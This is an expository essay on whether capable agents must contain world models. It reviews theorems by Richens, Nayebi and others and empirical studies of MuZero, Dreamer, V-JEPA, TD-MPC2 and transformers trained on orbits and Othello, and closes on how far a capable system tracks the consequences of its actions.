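Wentworth's agent makes perfect decisions, which real agents don't. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues consider agents that can fail. Their environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state s and takes an action a, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

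The agent receives instructions instead of rewards. A basic goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine basic goals in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ has, on every goal up to depth n, at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's chance of success. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 would achieve it at least 45% of the time.

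The proof uses either-or goals in which the agent's first move shows what it expects to happen. Suppose a greenhouse robot lifts pots from a bench, and its grip succeeds 70% of the time. Its goal is either to press the green button and then succeed at most k times in ten attempts, or to press the red button and then succeed more than k times in ten.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better button |
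|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches from red to green at k = 7. Someone who saw only the button presses could infer that the grip works about seven times in ten. A less reliable robot, with δ = 0.5, could press the wrong button at k = 6 or k = 7, where the worse option is more than half as likely to succeed as the better one, so its first green press might come at k = 6, 7 or 8.

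Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole set of transition probabilities. Each attempt uses two sub-goals (get to the state and take the action, then reach the right outcome), and the button press adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

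With a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the bound takes these values:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.0047 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.0015 |

Increasing the depth about a hundredfold makes the bound ten times smaller. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best success rate, but if it manages this on all goals up to depth 10,001, the bound for P = 0.5 is 0.022. This is because, as the number of attempts grows, one of the two buttons becomes nearly certain to succeed and the other nearly certain to fail for most values of k, so even a poor agent has to know which is which.

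The errors in the right-hand column are small in absolute terms but large relative to P. At depth 101 the error can be nearly five times P, so the agent may choose as if it believed the event never happened. Suppose that one grip in 1,000 jams the robot's hand. There is a 95% chance of no jam in 50 attempts, so a robot that knows the true risk will bet on "none", and so will a robot that thinks jams are impossible. On goals of this kind, two perfect decision-makers with these different beliefs would first choose differently at 693 attempts, which is a depth of 1,387. Reducing the error bound to a tenth of P takes a depth of 223 if P is 0.5 and about 222,000 if P is 0.001.

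Rare events can matter more than their frequency suggests, but these goals measure only success or failure, not how bad a failure is. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent damage. It therefore doesn't cover a world where a jam could burn down the greenhouse for good, even though an agent there would have an unusually strong reason to know how often jams happen.

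### Immediate goals, and a test with 20 states

An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know much less. A keeper who wants healthy seedlings tomorrow needs to know only whether watering or not watering gives them the better chance. It doesn't matter whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 9% and 8%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't put limits on any single transition probability from the choices of a perfect agent with only immediate goals. Their proof considers an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is equally good and the observer learns nothing from the agent's choices. Where actions have different effects, the choices can still show which action is better for a given result.

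The researchers also tested their method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They then recovered transition probabilities from the agents' first moves alone, using a simpler version of the either-or goals. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000.

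For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, which had learned slightly wrong probabilities. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

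The experiment is a useful check on the method but weak evidence for the larger claim. Each simulated agent learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model develops one anyway.

### New goals and changed environments

So far the agent's goals have varied while its world stayed the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers the opposite case, where the goal stays the same and someone changes the environment. In its example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn how it has altered the usual link between symptoms and risk.

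In their formal version, an agent observes some variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on the decision and the state of the environment. A change to the environment is an intervention that resets or shifts a variable, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change was made. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent makes the best decision under all these changes, its decisions determine every arrow and probability among the variables that affect its utility, directly or indirectly. This includes variables it never observes. Their method resembles the two-button trick. It mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes.

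The post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives an intuitive argument that, to control its utility through many disturbances, an agent must know how that utility depends on its direct causes. A disturbance can also affect those causes through their own causes, so the agent must know about these too, and so on upstream.

If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the recovered model is only approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when regret is small, and some weak arrows may be missing. The result also fails in rare, finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how widely the utility varies but not its average, so an agent that maximises expected utility can ignore it. The original proof covers only decisions, such as a diagnosis, that don't alter the relevant parts of the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts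 Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do alter them.

An agent needs some knowledge to cope with a changed environment that it doesn't need to pursue new goals in the same one. Richens and colleagues show this with a state that has two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within a single time step. In a greenhouse, X could be the dampness of the soil and Y the humidity of the air. A keeper who knows how watering and opening the vents change the two together can plan for any goal about soil and air. The keeper doesn't need to know whether damp soil makes the air humid or humid air makes the soil damp, because almost any set of transition probabilities is consistent with both. Then somebody installs a dehumidifier that holds the air at a fixed dryness. To predict whether the soil will dry out as well, the keeper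 now has to know which variable causes the other.

Even the keeper with the simpler task has some causal knowledge, because they know what their own actions cause. So "the agent has a causal model" can mean at least two things, and an agent that is very good at new goals might have only the more limited kind of model.

### Chance, averages and hidden states

The theorem about new goals originally applied only to agents that never choose at random and that see the whole state of their world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both conditions. The extended result needs a failure rate below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose a button achieves at least half the best success rate on every either-or goal while knowing nothing. Its guarantee is also weaker, with the largest possible error rising from 0.075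 to 0.12 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101.

Cifuentes also shows that an agent that doesn't choose at random needs to succeed at fewer goals than the original theorem assumes. Goals with two alternatives are enough, such as "get the outcome r times in a row, or fail to get it s times in a row". If the outcome has a probability of 0.3, a single success (30%) is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). As before, the point at which the agent switches from one alternative to the other reveals the probability.

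In the result for hidden states, the goals refer to the true states even when the agent can't see them, so the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. Its best strategy is to choose a button and then wander at random until it has made all the attempts. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent may not need to know the hidden world at all. For example, a keeper whose goals concern only what is visible doesn't need to distinguish two kinds of subsoil that never produce any observable difference.

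Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treats hidden states by asking what the agent can predict about its future observations. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and some event that may follow, and the agent bets for or against the event. Nayebi also replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with one that it do well on average. If the likelier side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent backs the wrong side with probability w, its regret as a fraction of the best success rate is

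δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose an event follows 80% of the time, so m is 0.3. An agent that backs the wrong side one time in ten wins 74% of its bets instead of 80%, a regret of 7.5%. If the event follows only 51% of the time, an agent that always backs the wrong side has a regret of 3.9%. An agent with low average regret must therefore get the clear cases right, but it can be wrong about every case that is close to 50-50. If average regret is 1% and half of all tests are at least as clear as 80 to 20, the agent backs the wrong side in at most 2.7% of those clear tests.

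A bet of this kind shows only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet on every test, so even perfect betting doesn't always determine the probabilities. Recovering them requires the agent to choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat this for many lotteries with different chances. With a perfect agent and ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, the typical error is at most 0.05. An agent that never faces the lotteries doesn't need to know whether an event has a 60% or an 80% chance, just as the assistant with one job needed only the word "likely".

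### What memory has to keep apart

An agent that can't see everything has to remember some of what it needs to know. The soil in a pot may look dry because nobody has watered it for three days, or because the sun has dried the surface since the last watering while the roots are still wet. A keeper who remembers nothing can't tell these cases apart, so they must treat both pots the same way.

Nayebi calculates how much such confusion hurts performance. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has an 80% chance after one and a 20% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases bets the same way in both, and its regret averages at least 37.5% over the pair. An agent with low regret on such pairs must therefore have different memories of the two histories in most pairs.

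*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that moves between several versions of an environment without being told which one it is in. If two versions require different actions in the same state, and any good policy must pass through that state, the agent's memory there must differ between the versions. Suppose a wrong turn lowers the agent's score by 0.5, every good policy reaches that turn, and later rewards count almost as much as early ones. If the agent's score is always within 0.05 of the best possible, someone reading its memory at that turn could tell the two versions apart at least 90% of the time.

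The researchers tested this in a small simulated world. A corridor leads to a fork with one target up and the other down, and in one version the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent is told which target to reach but has to try the controls to find out how they work. After the agents were trained, the researchers used a simple statistical classifier to guess the version from each agent's internal state at the fork. A blind guess would be right half the time.

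| Agent | Reached the right target | Version guessed correctly, first visit | Version guessed correctly, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Short window of recent steps | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Learned memory of positions | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Learned memory of positions and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |

No agent could know the version on a first visit, because the corridor contains no clue. After trying one branch and coming back, the agents with memory had recorded which version they were in. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing the same direction, because contradictory training left it hesitating at the fork. The other agents' failures probably have more to do with training than with missing information. When the researchers told the agents the version, one with learned memory still succeeded only 78% of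 the time, while one without memory succeeded every time.

Memory can contain more than the name of the version. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict its success on a set of simple one-step goals, it also approximately determines what each action will do next. The recovered model is only as detailed as those goals. In the experiment, another small network predicted the next position at the fork from an agent's memory and its action. Its predictions were wrong 17% of the time for the agent with a learned memory of positions, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. For the agent with no memory, the network did no better than that guess.

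The same theory allows an agent to forget a great deal. Yamin and colleagues call two versions of an environment control-equivalent if the same actions are good in every state for every goal the agent might have. Their theorem doesn't require the agent to tell such versions apart, even if they work quite differently. For example, a keeper of two greenhouses has to remember which one has a vent lever that works backwards, but can forget which has clay pots and which has plastic if the difference doesn't affect their care.

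Suppose two agents face the same tests with almost no regret, the tests bring out every clear difference between histories, and neither agent makes any distinction that the tests don't require. Nayebi concludes that their memories must then sort histories into exactly the same groups, though they may label the groups differently. This gives some support to the idea that capable agents come to share a view of the world, but the last condition is strong. Low regret doesn't stop an agent from remembering extra details, so two agents with spare memory could differ in any number of them. Like Wentworth's smallest possible summary, the condition makes most sense for an agent that has to limit what it remembers.

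### From "capable" to "models everything"

Each of these theorems starts with a set of states or observations and a family of goals or tests, and shows that the agent must know whatever success on those goals requires. The theorems don't show that a sufficiently capable agent must model everything. As Nayebi puts it, no such theorem implies that an agent must make distinctions "never tested by the goals". Value equivalence led to a similar conclusion, because a model that has to give correct plans for fewer purposes can leave out more.

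Success at a goal can depend on a distinction that isn't part of the goal's description. Someone trying to keep seedlings healthy, for example, will fail if they ignore soil moisture. The theorems don't show that an agent must know about things that make no difference to success on any of the goals. In the result about changed environments, these include variables that the agent affects but that never affect its utility. If water drains from the greenhouse into a river and nothing in the river ever affects the seedlings, an agent that cares only about seedlings can cope with every change to its environment without knowing that the river exists.

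The choice of states matters just as much. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. Adding ten yes-or-no features to the description, such as the colour of each pot, gives the same world 20,480 states and about 2.1 billion transition probabilities. An agent that achieves all goals in the first description has to know the 2,000. Its success doesn't show that it knows the rest unless its goals also involve the added features, as in "get a red pot to the left of a blue one". An agent could store the 2.1 billion probabilities compactly if the colours never changed or affected anything, but many details in the real world do change.

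When an agent is smaller than its world, we may learn more from the theorems about the limits of its capability than about the contents of its model. If success on every goal in a fully detailed world requires an accurate model of that world, an agent with no room for one can't succeed on every goal. Richens and colleagues make a related argument that training an AI agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that where nobody can learn such a model, success on long tasks isn't guaranteed. A bounded agent can still be very capable if it is good at a large but limited set of goals, and for that it may need only a partial model.

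How much more an agent must know as it becomes more capable depends on how it improves. If it fails less often at the same goals, or achieves longer versions of them, it needs more accurate probabilities for the states it already distinguishes, and eventually needs to know about rarer events. A chess program, for example, could improve until it never lost without needing to know anything about the room its opponent was sitting in. New goals, however, can require an agent to distinguish states it previously treated as the same.

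An agent can also know a probability in the theorems' sense without using it. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the probabilities from the agent's policy, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts. An enormous table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would, and an observer could extract the same probabilities by querying the table with thousands of goals. To track a consequence, an agent must also take it into account when choosing. A robot whose button presses reveal exactly how often it drops a pot might still grip one without considering what the pot would land on if it fell.

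## What trained AI systems model and leave out

Researchers have two ways to study the world model of a trained AI system. One is to look for information inside it by freezing the system's neural network and training a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict some fact about the world from the first network's internal activity. If a probe can recover the speed of a cart, the network encodes that speed, though the speed might not affect what the system does. The other way is to test what information the system uses, for example by making it plan with its model alone or by teaching it a new task that depends on the fact being tested.

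### MuZero, a model trained only for planning

A value-equivalent model gives the right results in planning even if it is wrong about much else. MuZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2020, applied this idea on a large scale. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi and learned to play Atari video games without a simulator to plan with. One of its networks turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a latent state. Another predicts the reward and the next latent state after an action, and a third estimates how good a latent state is and which actions look promising. MuZero uses these networks to search through many imagined sequences of actions before it moves. It is trained to predict rewards, values and choices of action, but not the next screen.

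In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model MuZero learns is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the same actions actually brought. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate. Errors grew over five to ten steps, even for the agent's own usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made large errors in predicting the rewards of the better behaviour that the same agents learned later.

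Errors of this kind limit planning, because a planner is supposed to find something better than what the agent already does. He et al. made MuZero agents search without their learned hints about promising actions. In the pole task, this search worked to some extent, though much less well than a search that used the true rules. In the other two tasks it failed completely. The hints normally keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model is most accurate, so the errors become a handicap only when the agent has to evaluate unfamiliar ones.

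In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a network that turns MuZero's latent states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku (five-in-a-row), the pictures were good for the first few imagined moves and blurry after 20. Atari pictures were worse. In Breakout, a game about hitting a ball, the ball was missing even before the model had predicted anything, although the agent played well. The latent state may still contain the ball, because a ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the network's training error.

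MuZero tolerates such errors partly because it averages its value estimates over many simulated positions. In Go and Gomoku, some estimates were too high and others too low, so the averages were more accurate than estimates from single distant positions. Deeper search kept improving play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues also found MuZero simulating moves after a game had ended. In one Gomoku search, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the model's estimate still favoured Black. MuZero did not clearly represent the end of the game, but this did no harm because its values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end.

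MuZero's training does not require the state the program imagines for a position to resemble the state it computes from a real observation of that position. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) reports that the two kinds of state occupied completely different regions of the latent space.

### Learning more than the task requires

The Dreamer agents suggest that a trained system can benefit from learning to predict its observations, not just what bears directly on its goals. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct what it sees as well as to predict rewards. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. When its designers blocked either the reward signals or the reconstruction signals from shaping its internal representations, they found that it depended mostly on reconstruction.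 *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, practised entirely inside its own world model and was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded play.

Rewards in Minecraft are rare, while every frame shows something about how the world works. Earlier work had suggested that this kind of richer feedback might help when data are scarce. An agent that doesn't yet know which details it will need can therefore do better by learning many of them, although a fully trained agent might need only a few.

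A model that predicts every pixel of a video uses much of its capacity on details like leaves. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict abstract features. During training, they hid patches of each video. One network computed features from the visible patches, and another used these to predict the features of the hidden ones. The targets came from a slowly updated copy of the first network, which helps prevent the useless solution of giving every video the same features. Such a model can represent the path of a moving object while ignoring the exact position of each blade of grass, which no network could predict.

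Assran and colleagues then froze the video network and used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor of what a robot arm's movements would do. Given pictures of the goal and no reward, the system picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) extends this approach by jointly training a robot to predict future features and choose its actions.

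This way of simplifying favours whatever is predictable, whether or not it is useful, so it differs from minimising the value of lost information. A robot that prunes tomatoes needs to know where a particular leaf hangs, even if nobody could have predicted its position, but may have no use for the easily predicted shadows that cross the greenhouse bench every afternoon. Predictable features seem to include much of what a robot arm needs, but learning them doesn't guarantee an understanding of physics. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) notes that video models still fail systematically on tests of causes, counterfactuals and physically impossible events.

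### Good control with a poor model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how well agents' models tracked three simple simulated machines (a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm). They gave each model a starting observation and a recorded list of actions, had it predict its future latent states, and compared these predictions with the latent states it formed from the real observations. A perfect model would score 100% however far ahead it predicted.

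The table shows results for swinging up the pole on the cart. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards, while LeWM learns only to predict, and a separate planner chooses the actions. Each system received either the exact state of the cart and pole or one image plus the true velocities.

| System and input | Match after 10 steps | Match after 30 steps | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, exact state | 97% | 83% | 878 |
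| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 80% | 5% | 865 |
| LeWM, exact state | 100% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99% | 94% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 scored almost as well with a model whose predictions were useless after 30 steps as with a good one. It plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned value estimate for everything later, so accuracy at step 30 matters little. LeWM has no such estimate. Swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps, and a planner that depends on the model needs it to stay accurate throughout.

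Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider checked this explanation by removing TD-MPC2's learned rewards, values and policy, then planning with only its predictions. Versions trained on exact states still scored about 900 on both the pendulum and the pole, but versions trained on images scored only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the pole. The image-trained models had therefore lost information that mattered for the task, and other parts of the agent had made up for it. This is a weaker success than value equivalence, which would let any suitable planner use the model.

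Probes, however, recovered positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions, relative to a probe trained on scrambled answers, and velocities with errors of 3–22%. A network can therefore encode the present state fairly well and still predict badly what happens next. The three machines are very simple, but the same pattern appeared in a larger TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that had learned 30 tasks. Across those tasks, its prediction accuracy had no detectable relationship with its scores. On most of the walking tasks, it scored close to the maximum even though its predictions at 30 steps had almost no accuracy.

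### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system trained only to predict learns the laws behind its data. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits it had never seen.

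Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained them with a force that is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance, a law that also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had made the step from Kepler's approach to Newton's by training it a little more on forces and examining how it filled in the remaining ones. They call this an inductive bias probe. It tests what a network uses when it learns something new, which an ordinary probe does not.

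The transformer predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time from the same amount of data.

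The transformer may have done poorly because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so encoding it would barely improve predictions of the path. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues supplied the force at two points on each test orbit, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the transformer did no better. A small test of three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results. However, those models were given only ten forces per solar system and not told that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

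Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on 20 million lists of moves from the board game Othello, after which at least 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. When trained further to reconstruct the board, the networks often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced boards that allowed exactly the right set of next moves. On other new tasks, they tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at telling different boards apart when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same.

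If the training goal decides which distinctions matter, we would expect the networks to merge boards that have the same legal moves. But they must also encode some differences between those boards, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, and a network that had discarded the difference would soon start to suggest illegal moves. Earlier studies by Li, Nanda and others found the board in the internal activity of Othello networks. The networks seem to encode more of the board than they use when they learn something new from a few examples. With further training, the transformer could also identify which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network not previously trained on Othello, so its earlier training had helped.

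Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the orbit result in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing part of the failure to how the planets' positions were fed into the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. Before training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. Using fewer bins helped. In a simpler task with one moving object, a network with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of space. Finer categories can therefore make a model worse if there isn't enough data to learn how they relate.

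Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a simple probe could recover.

| Past positions visible | Newton's forces | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |

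Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's laws need, but they are far too few to fit an ellipse. A tight limit on memory therefore pushed the network towards the more general law. The network with the longer memory learned Kepler's method and predicted orbits more accurately, so training did not favour a switch to Newton's laws. Davis's argument about scripts and goals similarly implied that an agent's mix of resources affects the form of its model as well as its size.

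Liu and colleagues showed that a network can encode Newton's forces, but this answers only part of the challenge from Vafa and colleagues, who had asked whether a network would apply those forces to a new problem. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

### Modelling only the actions that work

The systems described so far left things out as a by-product of training. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) chose what to leave out by having a robot predict the results of only the actions that were likely to work.

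In this theory, every action has an intent, which specifies what should happen if the robot takes that action in a given state. Formally, the intent is a probability distribution over the sequences of events that may follow. The intent of "pick up the orange block" is that the block ends up in the gripper. An action meets its intent to degree ζ if the distance between the intended distribution and the real one is at most ζ, so a lower ζ means a closer match. An affordance is a pair of a state and an action that meets its intent to the required degree in that state. "Pick up the orange block" forms an affordance with a state in which the gripper is beside the block, but not with one in which the gripper is across the room and would close on nothing.

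Some intents depend only on the robot's body and what is in front of it. For example, a gripper can lift an uncovered block whether the job is to build a tower or clear the table. Others depend on the job. Putting the red block on the blue one is useful for building a tower but pointless if both belong in a box. Khetarpal and colleagues call an affordance robust if the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen task is at most δ.

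Their first theorem is a partial version of the result by Richens and colleagues that general agents must contain world models. Consider an agent that doesn't choose at random and faces tasks of up to n steps. On any one task, the probability that its chance of success falls more than ζ short of the best possible is less than δ. Its policy must then encode a model of the actions it can afford. The characteristic error of the recovered probabilities is

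φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) )

and the chance that an error is larger than this by ε or more is at most ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)). With n = 100 and both ζ and δ at 0.1, φ is 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.155 is at most 1.5%. If δ rises to 0.4, the formula gives a limit greater than 1 for the same error margin, which guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't require the agent to know anything about actions outside its affordances.

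A second theorem concerns how much time a partial model saves. Suppose a robot has 20 possible actions, a task needs one particular sequence of five, and the planner guesses sequences at random. It will need 3.2 million guesses on average. If only four of the actions are affordances, the solution uses no others, and the planner guesses only from those four, the average falls to 1,024. But the planner will never find a solution that includes an action the model leaves out.

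Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small share of the guesses. If the share is 10%, the robot needs about 1,700 guesses when the solution uses only affordances and about 62,000 when one of the solution's five actions is missing from the model. They also describe a planner that doesn't need to know the best share in advance. The theorem guarantees that this planner needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many guesses as it would with the best share, where L is the length of the sequence. For five actions this factor is 35, so the planner needs at most about 36,000 guesses in the first case and 1.8 million in the second. The advantage over a full model is much larger for long plans than for short ones.

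The researchers tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action. In the full version, the planner could query the language model about any action. In the partial version, the language model first listed the actions that would work, and the planner searched only those. Each search was limited to four simulations, and the figures are averages over four runs.

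| Measure | Full model | Partial model | Partial model with correct affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search score, 3 blocks | 0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| Steps to finish, 3 blocks | More than 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Calls to the language model, 3 blocks | 40 | 43 | 16 |
| Reward when acting, 5 blocks | 0.79 | 1.56 | – |
| Reward when acting, 7 blocks | −0.84 | 0.21 | – |

The partial model did better at every size, though there were only four runs and its rewards with seven blocks varied widely. With three blocks, it saved simulations but made slightly more calls to the language model than the full version did. The researchers had also specified the robot's basic abilities in advance, for example that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it. The test is good evidence that a planner with little time benefits from ignoring impossible actions, but much weaker evidence that an agent can work out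 for itself which actions to ignore.

In a separate test, in which a robot had to stack three blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner a perfect world model, the simulator itself, and varied only the accuracy of the list of affordances. Within a fixed search budget, wrong lists led to what they call "catastrophic failures", because even a perfect simulator couldn't help with actions that the planner never simulated.

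### Whether larger models contain more of the world

Larger networks usually make better world models, but the size of the gain depends on the environment. In *From Word to World* (2025), language models predicted what would happen next in text environments. Models with 1.5 billion parameters captured the main rules of highly structured environments, and bigger ones improved only marginally, while accuracy in open-ended environments kept rising with size. Theories of limited capacity would predict this, because extra capacity doesn't help a model that already contains every useful distinction in a small world.

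Results for video models are similar but less tidy. In *WoW* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters performed 19% better than one with 2 billion, and one with 14 billion performed 6% better than the 7-billion model. Because the first step was a larger increase in size, the gain per doubling fell only from about 10% to 6%. Assran and colleagues enlarged their video network from 300 million parameters to a billion, which raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.5 percentage points.

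*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) trained five models of a multiplayer video game, from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, on the same data. Larger models could score better by producing sharper pictures, without getting better at tracking what is happening in the game, so the paper also tested what the models encode. At each increase in size, a simple probe could locate the game's ball more precisely from the model's internal features.

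This is the most direct evidence that larger models encode the state of their world more accurately, but it only covers how precisely they encode one variable, which the researchers chose. None of these studies measured how many causes or effects a model includes, so a larger model might represent the same things more precisely without representing more things. More complicated worlds are also harder for a model of fixed size. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's test of 30 tasks, the model's predictions were less accurate for machines with more moving parts.

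Extra information also doesn't necessarily affect what a system does. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested agents that receive both raw records of past attempts and lessons that their own language model has condensed from such records. The researchers altered each kind of experience to see whether the agents' behaviour changed. Across six versions of the language model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, larger agents succeeded more often, but agents of every size largely ignored the lessons and responded much more to changes in the raw records. Poor lessons are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because larger models should write better ones. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and the strongest systems may make better use of what they have learned.

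## Would a far more capable system track many more consequences?

The studies of larger and smaller networks compared systems of fairly similar capability. A far more capable system might foresee and account for many more effects of its actions, perhaps nearly all of them, as some discussions of advanced AI assume. But "track" covers several abilities, which need not improve together. A system can also become more capable without its goals getting broader or the world getting easier to predict.

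### Predicting, considering and weighing an effect

Suppose a greenhouse keeper fertilises tomatoes, and some of the fertiliser washes into a stream, where it feeds algae that suffocate the fish. The keeper may know enough to explain this if a neighbour asks, yet never think of the stream when measuring out the fertiliser. A keeper who does think of the stream may still use just as much because they don't care about the fish.

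| Sense of "track" | What the keeper does | How an observer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Can predict the effect | Says, if asked, that the fish will die | Ask |
| Considers the effect while planning | Thinks of the fish when choosing the dose | Have the keeper plan aloud |
| Gives the effect weight | Uses less fertiliser because of the fish | Remove the fish and see whether the dose changes |

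An agent fully tracks a consequence only if it considers that consequence and gives it weight. Greater capability most directly improves prediction. For example, the error bound that tightens with goal depth limits how wrong an agent's implied probabilities can be, but it doesn't limit what the agent considers when it acts.

Skill can even reduce how much an agent considers. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human experts and reports that novices typically deliberate carefully over all the options. Experts usually recognise the kind of situation they are in and see at once what to do. They simulate what might happen mainly when the situation is unfamiliar.

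An effect can also influence a choice without anybody considering it. Sotala retells the psychologist Gary Klein's account of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water did little, and the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He had not predicted the collapse, so a list of the consequences he considered would have left out the most important one, but years of experience had taught him to leave when a fire behaved strangely.

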